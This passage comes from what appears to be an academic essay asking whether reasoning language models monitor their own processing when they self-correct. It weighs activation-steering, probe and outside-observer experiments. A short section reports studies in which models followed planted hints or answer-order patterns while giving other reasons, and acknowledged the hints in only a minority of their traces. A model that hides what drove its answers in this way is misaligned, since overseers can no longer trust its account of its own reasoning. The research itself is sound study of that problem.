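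A reasoning model faces Mara's problem when it has memorised a product wrongly, since recalling it again gives the same result. The model might not need state-level thought either to see that it should calculate the product instead, because the text already shows no working for that line. A habit of calculating any large product that appears without working would be enough.

A model might recall the answers to two multiplications, strongly favoring the first over any alternative and the second only slightly, and write both in the same way. If it then distrusted only the second, it would be using information about how it arrived at each answer, because the text alone would not distinguish them. It would not need to write a sentence such as "I believed it on poor grounds", and writing one would not show that it had used this information. But the self-monitoring reading does require the information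 to function as information about the model's processing, and a habit triggered by missing working would not meet that requirement.

### Whether a written step is a thought

"I believed it on poor grounds" implies that there was a belief. In a reasoning trace, the obvious candidate for that belief is the written step, but it is debatable whether a step is a mental state, a record of one, or only text.

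The case for "only text" is that a step's meaning does not depend on anyone having thought it. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova compares a language model's descriptions of itself to a fictional character's diary. The diary may read as if someone were looking inward, but the character never had those thoughts, and readers can't infer from it what the author was thinking. A step planted in a model's reasoning didn't come from the model's own thinking either, although the model processes it just as it would a step it wrote itself.

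A step could instead be a record, like an entry in a lab notebook. It accurately records which tokens entered the trace, but it is a poor record of what the model computed. The trace may contain 398 because the sampler drew it, even though the model gave 408 a higher probability. A person who writes 398 has usually at least thought of it as the answer. Later steps in the trace may also be misleading records. Zhao and colleagues found verification steps with almost no effect on the final answer, and Phan and colleagues' models often gave a right answer after a trace that reached a wrong one.

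Some philosophers would count the text a model writes as part of its thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. They argue that the notebook entry is one of Otto's beliefs because it plays the same role for him as an ordinary memory. A model's written steps are similar in some ways. The model can use them at every later token, and writing down intermediate results such as 340 and 68 makes them available to its early layers, which could not otherwise use them.

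The comparison is less apt in other ways. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, whereas a model may write a step and then reject it. A planted step can also play the same role as one the model wrote. If playing that role makes a step part of the model's thinking, the model could have a thought it did not produce.

Clark and Chalmers's view fits steps that later steps depend on, but not steps that make no difference. Even if the written "398" is one of the model's beliefs, "398 is wrong" need not be a judgement about the model's own state, because the model can evaluate "398" as a claim about multiplication without representing it as a belief. People do the same when they notice that something they believed is false.

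### What "I made a mistake" adds

"I made a mistake" is common in reasoning traces and seems more personal than "that is wrong". It adds the claims that the speaker produced the step and that producing it was a failure. Neither claim is about a belief, so a typist can also say "I made a mistake" after hitting the wrong key.

"I made a mistake" can be false when "that is wrong" is true. If an experimenter planted "398", or the model wrote it as a deliberate trial value, the step is wrong but the model did not make a mistake. To write "I made a mistake" accurately, a model has to correctly identify who wrote the step. It can usually do this without any special information, because the steps in its own turn are almost always its own.

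When a model writes a phrase such as "I made a mistake" about a multiplication, what it does next is a better guide to whether the phrase is more than a habit. If it only recalculates that product, "that is wrong" would have led to the same correction. If it also rechecks other products it calculated in the same way, it has treated the error as evidence about how it was working. Even then, a judgement about the text, such as "the products above have no working, and one was wrong", could explain the rechecking. That explanation is harder to defend if the model rechecks only the products it had been unsure of and the text shows no difference between those and the others.

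### Zakharova's missing subject

Zakharova argues that attributing introspection to language models raises a deeper problem than whether their reports are accurate. She criticises what she calls the lightweight account, which she draws mainly from the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish. On this account, a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She thinks this account leaves out the subject who has those states, and offers three objections, each of which she considers sufficient by itself.

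Her first argument is that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists while it happens. Following Jonathan Birch, she argues that a language model has no such subject. Derek Parfit held that a person persists through the right kind of causal links between psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. A conversation with a model has only a textual record, "essentially an external memory store that is read at each step". Different computers may process this record at different times.

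This applies less clearly to a single trace than to a series of conversations. Within a trace, the model also draws on cached activations, which are internal states that causally affect later ones, though they are not private memories. Experiments on error correction are unlikely to settle whether such links are of the right kind for a subject, because that is a question about personal identity. Zakharova also accepts that some readers might think a subject that lasts only for a single pass through the network could introspect.

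Zakharova also argues, without relying on persistence, that models lack what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification, because they judge themselves from public text. I can be wrong about whether I am hungry or anxious, but when I feel it in the usual way, I can't be right about the feeling and wrong about whose it is.

Zakharova discusses an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan in which a model wrote a passage and then estimated its own temperature setting. The model often got this right by considering the passage's style. Zakharova compares this to asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from it whether they felt anxious, which they could also do with anyone else's paragraph. She concludes that the model isn't introspecting, because the question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" makes sense for it.

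She suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes such an experiment by Song, Lederman and colleagues, who found that models were no better at estimating the temperature of their own text than that of other models' text.

The objection applies directly to "I made a mistake". A model that writes this about a step someone else inserted into its reasoning may be right that there was a mistake but wrong about who made it. People make the same error when they judge their work by its results. Logan and Crump's typists took the blame for errors that a program had inserted on the screen, yet they slowed down only after their own errors. Misidentification therefore shows that a particular judgement rests on public evidence, but whoever makes the judgement may still have another source of information.

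Zakharova's last objection is that the lightweight account is too broad. She describes a heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, share their readings, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors its own states and uses the information, but nobody would say that it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that thermostat readings are not mental states. She answers that their account does not require a system to represent its states as mental, so the monitoring could work the same way whether or not the states are mental.

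This is a good objection to calling all self-monitoring introspection, but Zakharova allows that a system without a subject could still monitor its own functioning. Such a system could treat the product of a multiplication as unreliable because of how it had computed it, and her arguments are not evidence that models don't do this.

### The sceptical case and the replies to it

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that nothing in training gives models much reason to develop introspection. During pretraining, they predict text that others wrote, so looking at their own states would help them little. Training for helpfulness mostly rewards knowing what users like. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the stage most likely to encourage introspection, because the model works with its own text and might benefit from knowing when to change course. But a model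 can judge that a line of reasoning is misguided or fruitless just by reading it, as it can with a user's text. Anyone who claims that introspection helps has to explain what it adds to reading the text.

Mara's tiredness is one possible answer. Rereading a line adds little when the reader is likely to repeat the mistake, and knowing how the line was produced can then improve the check. A model could therefore benefit from such information, but this doesn't show that training has taught any model to use it.

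The essay also questions whether a model would connect its internal states with the "I" in its text. Most first-person text in its training data was written by others. If a model continues a discussion thread in which someone starts to describe her mental imagery, the model's own states are irrelevant to what she will write next. A dialogue between a user and an assistant looks much like such a thread, so even a model that could introspect might not do so when it writes the assistant's part.

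The same reasoning suggests another explanation of Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", in which Claude disowned an inserted word unless the researchers had altered its earlier activations. People online often disown text that doesn't fit, for example by explaining that a cat walked across the keyboard. A good text predictor has to detect such breaks and predict an apology or excuse. It could do so efficiently by storing its predictions of what comes next and comparing them with what appears. Altering the activations would have changed those predictions to match the inserted word, so Claude would have had no break to detect.

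On this explanation, the model still uses information from its earlier processing that it did not get by rereading the text. It lacks only a representation of that information as being about itself. The explanation therefore counts more strongly against introspection than against simple forms of self-monitoring, although the stored expectation is about content.

The essay also questions Lindsey's experiment on injected thoughts. An injected concept might simply make Claude more likely to talk about it, and the question about injected thoughts would give it an opportunity. Claude could then mention the concept without examining its own state, just as someone who is pinched can cry "ouch" without examining her pain. The essay's author suggested a prompt that would let the model bring up any concept without claiming to have detected an injection. Lindsey replied that this wording did not change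 the results much, which counts against the idea that Claude claimed to detect an injection only because that was the easiest way to mention the concept.

In a comment on the essay, another researcher describes a test meant to avoid the problem. The test adds a concept to the model's activations at one of five sentences, and the model has to identify the sentence. A tendency to talk about the concept would not help it choose correctly. The researcher reports that accuracy rises with model size, and concludes that the models have genuine access to their internal states. The essay's author agrees that the design is better, but finds the results "suspiciously good" for such small models and is not ready to call the ability introspection.

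Finding the altered sentence requires the model to use a difference that is not in the words. But the added concept may distort the sentence's meaning, as it may have done with "bread", and the model could then pick the sentence that seems oddest. It would be reporting something true about its activations by judging a sentence.

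## Experiments that could separate the two readings

The altered-sentence experiment shows a general difficulty. Researchers want to change how a model processed a text without changing how it represents the text's meaning, but the same activations carry both. They have tried to get around this by editing activations, comparing models with outside observers, asking about things the trace doesn't mention, and removing stock phrases of self-correction.

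### Same text, different activations

In the most direct experiment, a model processes the same text twice, and researchers alter its activations in one of the runs. Because the text is the same, a difference in behavior would be evidence of self-monitoring if the alteration didn't change how the model understands the problem and the steps. If it did, the content reading could also explain the difference, because a model uses its activations to evaluate text.

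Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used this design to study competing answers. They told two models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, something false, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. To find out which answer was active as the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. If the model went on to write about New York, they counted New York as present. The "belief dominance" of an answer $b$ is the share of these tests in which it appears:

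$$D_b = \frac{1}{nL} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{L} s_{jk}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the model's reasoning in tokens and $L$ is the number of layers. The score $s_{jk}$ is 1 if the activations at position $j$ and layer $k$ produce the answer and 0 if they don't. With 10 positions and 20 layers there are 200 tests, and an answer that appears in 90 of them has a dominance of 0.45.

The researchers then borrowed a neuroscience technique called neurofeedback, in which people see readings of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. Each model saw 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3, for low, medium or high dominance of one of the answers, and had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Guessing would give 33%. On factual questions, Gemma labelled 42–48% correctly and Llama 46–54%. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma labelled 39–43% correctly, while Llama's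 34–35% was not reliably better than guessing.

Beating chance (33%) is a low bar here, because a question's wording helps predict its label. When the prompt only mentioned the wrong answer, as in "Ankara is a city", the right answer was clearly dominant in Gemma, with a median lead of 0.34. When the prompt asserted the wrong answer, that answer led by 0.35. A classifier that detected only whether the prompt made a false claim could probably beat chance too.

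The causal experiment deals with this by keeping the wording fixed. The researchers added activations that encoded the wrong answer while the model read the question, and compared the labels it gave with and without them. These are the results for factual questions:

| Label given | Without added activations | With added activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma: wrong answer "high" | 17% | 47% |
| Gemma: right answer "high" | 35% | 23% |
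| Llama: wrong answer "high" | 7% | 24% |
| Llama: right answer "high" | 36% | 5% |

With pronouns, the effect was less consistent in Gemma and absent in Llama. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that a model relying on superficial patterns in the text would not have changed its labels, and conclude that these models monitor their beliefs. This argument works against a classifier that uses only the words in the text, but it is weaker against the content reading, because adding "New York" to the activations may make New York seem more prominent in the question. A model that had learned to answer 3 when the false claim stood out would then answer 3 more often. The researchers also leave open how models would use such monitoring to update their beliefs, so the study doesn't connect monitoring to revision.

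Experiments on injected thoughts face similar objections. The added vector might make the model say "yes, I detect something" without its noticing anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the reply that a vector for a concept like bread has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to say yes in general, including to "Can humans breathe underwater?" This shift entirely explained its apparent detection of injected thoughts. The paper notes that much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may not have this problem.

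Lederman and Mahowald investigated another possibility, "probability matching". If a vector makes the model assign more probability to text about bread, an ordinary prompt becomes improbable, and the model can report an anomaly for that reason. Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an odd prompt from altered activations. Given a choice between "nothing changed" and "activations changed", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did better than chance. When "the input changed" was a third option, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. That result fits the content reading, though a defender of self-monitoring could reply that even a vague signal that something is wrong can prompt a re-check.

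Experiments could use random noise instead of concept vectors, since noise doesn't put any particular idea into the text. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a paper by Fornasiere and colleagues whose title says that language models recognise noise applied to their activations. But noise could still distort how the model processes the prompt, and the model might react to that distortion.

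Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, and named 71.2% of concepts they had not trained on. Models can evidently learn to report changes in their activations, but this doesn't show that they use the ability without being trained to.

### Applying the design to a calculation

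To study error detection, researchers could replace Paris and New York with 408 and 398. They would fix the text as the correct equation "17 × 24 = 408" and add a vector for 398 to the model's activations at the equals sign, so that the cache records nearly equal support for the two answers. They would then remove the vector, let the model continue, and count how often it rechecks the multiplication. In a separate continuation from the same altered cache, they would show the model the same equation in a pupil's homework and ask whether it is right.

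The numbers below are invented, but they show how the results could differ:

| | Model rechecks its own step | Model accepts the pupil's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 25% | 98% |
| Added contest, pattern A | 50% | 98% |
| Added contest, pattern B | 50% | 60% |

In pattern A, the model has become less confident in its own calculation but still accepts the equation, as the self-monitoring reading predicts. In pattern B, the vector has changed the value the model assigns to 17 × 24, so the content reading explains the extra rechecks.

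A defender of the content reading could explain pattern A by saying that the pupil's equation comes later in the text, where the vector's influence has faded. Putting both equations at the same distance from the altered position would test this. Adding activity for an unrelated number would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the experiment found no extra rechecks, a defender of self-monitoring could object that the artificial contest didn't resemble the model's natural uncertainty, and that objection would be hard to disprove.

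This experiment would measure whether the model goes back to a step. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues and the injected-thought studies measured labels and reports instead.

### Comparing a model with an outside observer

If a model has information about its own processing that isn't in the text, it should predict its own errors better than an equally capable model that reads the same text. If it only re-evaluates the text's content, the two should predict those errors equally well, and a more capable model should predict them better.

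The comparison goes back to Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's actual behaviour to make the same predictions. With GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3 models, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. But they report that this worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones or on tasks unlike the training data.

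One of the researchers wrote in a forum discussion, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, that the mechanism may be "self-simulation", and that it is easy to find tasks on which models have no advantage. A model that simulates itself works out what it would answer and then describes that answer. This predicts outputs well but errors poorly. For example, a model that has wrongly memorised 17 × 24 as 398 can correctly predict that it will say 398, but it will also expect that answer to be right.

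A model may also be better at predicting itself for reasons unrelated to introspection. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues point out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and that these differences alone could make one of them better at predicting itself. Their tests of 21 open models found no evidence of introspection. Song and other colleagues apply the same standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which reports the experiment on guessing temperature settings, where the results were also negative.

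*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A second test hid the answers so that Qwen could not benefit from knowing more and marking Llama's answers. The results again showed little sign of self-knowledge.

A crossed design can separate self-knowledge from general ability. Let $s_{ij}$ be the AUROC of model $i$ at predicting the errors of model $j$:

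$$\text{self-advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{11} - s_{21}) + (s_{22} - s_{12})\right]$$

Suppose model 1 scores 0.85 on its own errors and 0.80 on model 2's, while model 2 scores 0.76 on its own and 0.78 on model 1's. Model 1 beats model 2 by 0.07 on model 1's errors and by 0.04 on model 2's. The self-advantage is half the difference between these leads, or 0.015, so most of model 1's lead on its own errors comes from general ability.

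A model could monitor itself and still show a self-advantage of zero, because the faults that cause its errors can also keep it from noticing them. For example, a model that has memorised the wrong product for a multiplication will accept its own mistake, where an outside checker would catch it. This disadvantage could cancel out the benefit of having information about its own uncertainty.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied models' activations instead of their predictions. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe could predict one model's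 success from signs that another would succeed.

The researchers then kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions than an outside observer's. When the observers included a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage for the three smaller models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The published percentages imply that the better probe still scored only about 0.50 to 0.57, where guessing would score 0.50. Part of the gap may arise because the observer's own memory makes its probe less accurate on these questions, but this would also mean that models carry private information about what they can recall.

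There was no such advantage in maths, the subject of most research on self-correction. On one set of grade-school problems, the observers' activations often gave better predictions than the model's own. A defender of self-monitoring can reply that these probes used activations from the question alone, before the model had calculated anything to monitor. The experiment would be more informative if it compared two probes at the end of a calculation, one on the activations of the model that wrote it and one on those of an observer given the same trace.

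Behavioural studies have mostly found that models predict their own behaviour no better than an outside observer would. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, then asked them to predict these rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when other models' answers about themselves were used as the predictions. Frontier models did no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

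This result is only limited evidence against error monitoring. In the capability evaluation, the one closest to predicting errors, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because the same subjects were hard for all the models. Each model therefore had almost no distinctive pattern of its own to predict. The study also tested knowledge of rates across whole groups of questions, and a model might detect a problem in one calculation without being able to tell how often it fails at algebra.

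*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports two games that avoid asking models about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Most models delegated more often on questions they had earlier got wrong than on those they had got right. However, the correlation between the choice and the earlier result never exceeded 0.32, and models could also use surface cues such as question length. The game doesn't test whether an outside observer could delegate just as well.

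In the Second Chance Game, researchers tell the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and ask for a different one. As a control, they say that the answer was lost in transmission. Some models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong than in the control. In the four models whose probabilities were available, 44–73% of the changed answers were the option that originally had the second-highest probability. The models may have produced these answers without any record of their earlier ones, by solving the question again and avoiding the most probable option.

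*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access "mixed". For correctness in maths, the results so far lean towards no advantage, but researchers have not yet run the crossed comparison on natural errors within long traces.

### Features of processing that the trace does not state

A system that monitors its own processing might be able to report accurately on more than its errors, such as how long it has been working, which method it used or what influenced its answer. The content reading predicts that a model can do this only where the information is in the text or can be inferred from it.

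Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues cite this in their survey of metacognition as a failure of simple monitoring. But the length of a trace is a property of the text, so a model that only evaluated text should have been able to estimate it too. People are also bad at saying how many words they have just spoken, yet they can notice their own slips. The finding is evidence against a broad ability to self-monitor, but we can infer little from it about error detection.

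The survey contrasts R1 with two of its distilled versions, which maintain reliable internal estimates of their relative position in the reasoning. A model that has written 2,000 of an eventual 8,000 tokens is at 25%, and to estimate this it must anticipate how much is left as well as count what it has written. The models may not really differ in this respect, though, because R1 might contain a similar estimate without being able to report or act on it.

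Influences on an answer make a better test because the trace may not mention them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models followed this pattern on new questions but generally gave other reasons for their choices. Chen and colleagues later found that models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces.

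These results count against general monitoring, but a model could register an influence and leave it out of its explanation because explanations in its training data rarely mention such influences. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

According to Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, whereas GPT-4o could not. A further test is whether another model could guess the same weights from the description of the decision. If so, GPT-5's reports may reflect a good general theory of how such decisions are made, which would fit the content reading.

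Models may also be able to monitor only some of their internal states. Liu and colleagues describe a neurofeedback study in which models could report or control only a small part of their activation space. It is unknown whether errors in a calculation fall within that part.

Cacioli tested whether the behavior of 20 models generalized across subjects, using 524 questions in six areas. Only 8 models behaved consistently across all six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by 8 percentage points in one area and by 93 in another. This spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's accuracy in the second area implies only two wrong answers out of 88. GLM-5's difference was zero in one area and 59 points in another, where it had only about five wrong answers.

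Better data might still show that monitoring varies by subject, but that could fit both readings. Judging content is easier in familiar subjects, and Cacioli notes that human metacognition also varies between domains. Liu and colleagues knew of no work on whether a single mechanism underlies a model's performance across domains. Finding a single mechanism that tracked errors, methods and influences would be much stronger evidence for self-monitoring than a high score in any one area.

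### Training without the language of self-correction

Models learn to write "Wait" from text, so researchers could try to remove that influence. They would train a model on traces without words of self-correction, then give it correct and faulty versions of the same solution. If the model's revisions were only learned phrases, it should no longer check anything when given the faulty version. If it evaluates the steps, it should still respond to the error in other ways, such as recalculating, using the correct number later or taking longer to finish.

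No study discussed here has done the whole experiment, but several have done parts of it. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, removed "wait", "but wait" and similar phrases from traces before training on them. It concluded that self-reflection and long reasoning are essential to its models' performance. However, it studied how shorter traces affect performance and did not test whether a particular error changes what the model does next.

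*First Try Matters* (2025) describes a way to control how many reflections a model trains on. The researchers cut each trace after a chosen candidate answer, added the marker that ends thinking, and had the original model write the final response. Training on more reflections raised accuracy and lengthened outputs, even though most reflections in these traces don't change the answer. The method shortens the checking at the end of a trace but leaves the language of correction in the rest.

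*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocks words like "wait" while a model is writing. This can show whether the model needs the word at that moment, but not what it would have learned without it, because the model is already trained.

The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, which also tested models without adding "Wait," to the faulty reasoning. They still recovered from some errors, sometimes without mentioning any mistake. The paper found that accuracy with "Wait," fits a simple mixture:

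$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1 - e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $e$ is how often the model explicitly reflects after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the added text is "Wait, I made a mistake", and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is its accuracy from silent correction with nothing added. If a model reflects explicitly 40% of the time and the two accuracies are 50% and 20%, its accuracy after "Wait," should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. So "Wait," helps mainly when it leads the model to say that something is wrong. Some correction happens with nothing added, and in those cases the model may just have recalculated, as it may have in the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found.

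A full experiment would need at least three training sets. One would leave out the phrases but keep the corrections. Another would leave out every passage in which the writer corrects a mistake. The third would leave out an equal amount of ordinary text, to show the effect of shortening the traces. Even then, the pretraining data would still contain people correcting themselves, and filtering all of that out would take a lot of work. It would be easier to start with Kou and colleagues' models that almost never write "wait" after reinforcement learning.

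This experiment separates habit from evaluation better than it separates the two readings. A model that recalculated after an error without writing "Wait" could be evaluating the equation or responding to its own uncertainty. To tell which, researchers would also have to change the model's activations while keeping the text fixed.

### If self-monitoring requires a concept of oneself

So far, self-monitoring has meant using information about one's own processing as such. A stricter definition could also require that the system be able to think of the processing as its own. No single experiment could then settle the question, because each one tests a particular link between a state and a behaviour, and an engineer could build that link into a system that has no concept of itself. For example, the engineer could trigger a recheck when competition between two answers crosses a threshold, use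 a copy of the model's weights to predict its outputs, or add a counter that reports the length of its trace.

A model's failure in an experiment wouldn't settle the question either. Nisbett and Wilson's participants had a concept of themselves, but they misreported why they had made their choices.

A more demanding experiment would look for a single representation that, when changed, alters which steps the model rechecks, how accurate it expects to be and which calculations it says it was unsure of, but not how it judges the same steps in another model's work. Researchers could also show a model a record of a system's mistakes, such as a tendency to drop minus signs, without naming the system, and later reveal that the record is the model's own. A model with a concept of itself should then check its signs, but a model that had only learned to treat text about "you" as an instruction might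 do the same.

In a related experiment, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own records than from another model's. This doesn't rule out a self-concept, since a model could identify a record as its own and still predict poorly from it. Evidence for a self-concept would have to come from how many such abilities fit together, and people could reasonably disagree about how many are enough.

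The predictions below therefore concern the narrower claim, that a model uses information about its own processing:

| Experiment | Self-monitoring reading predicts | Content reading predicts | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change activations, keep the text | Rechecks change while the model's view of the step stays the same | Rechecks change only if the model's view of the problem or step changes | Labels and reports change; no test yet on rechecks of a calculation |
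| Compare with an outside observer | The model predicts its own errors better than an equally able observer | No advantage once ability is equal | Small advantage on disputed factual questions, none in maths |
| Ask about unstated features | Some success where the text gives no clue | Success only where the text gives clues | Mixed; models often omit what influenced them |
| Remove learned phrasing | Errors still change behaviour, especially after unreliable processing | Errors still change behaviour, whoever made them | Only partial versions; some silent correction without "Wait" |
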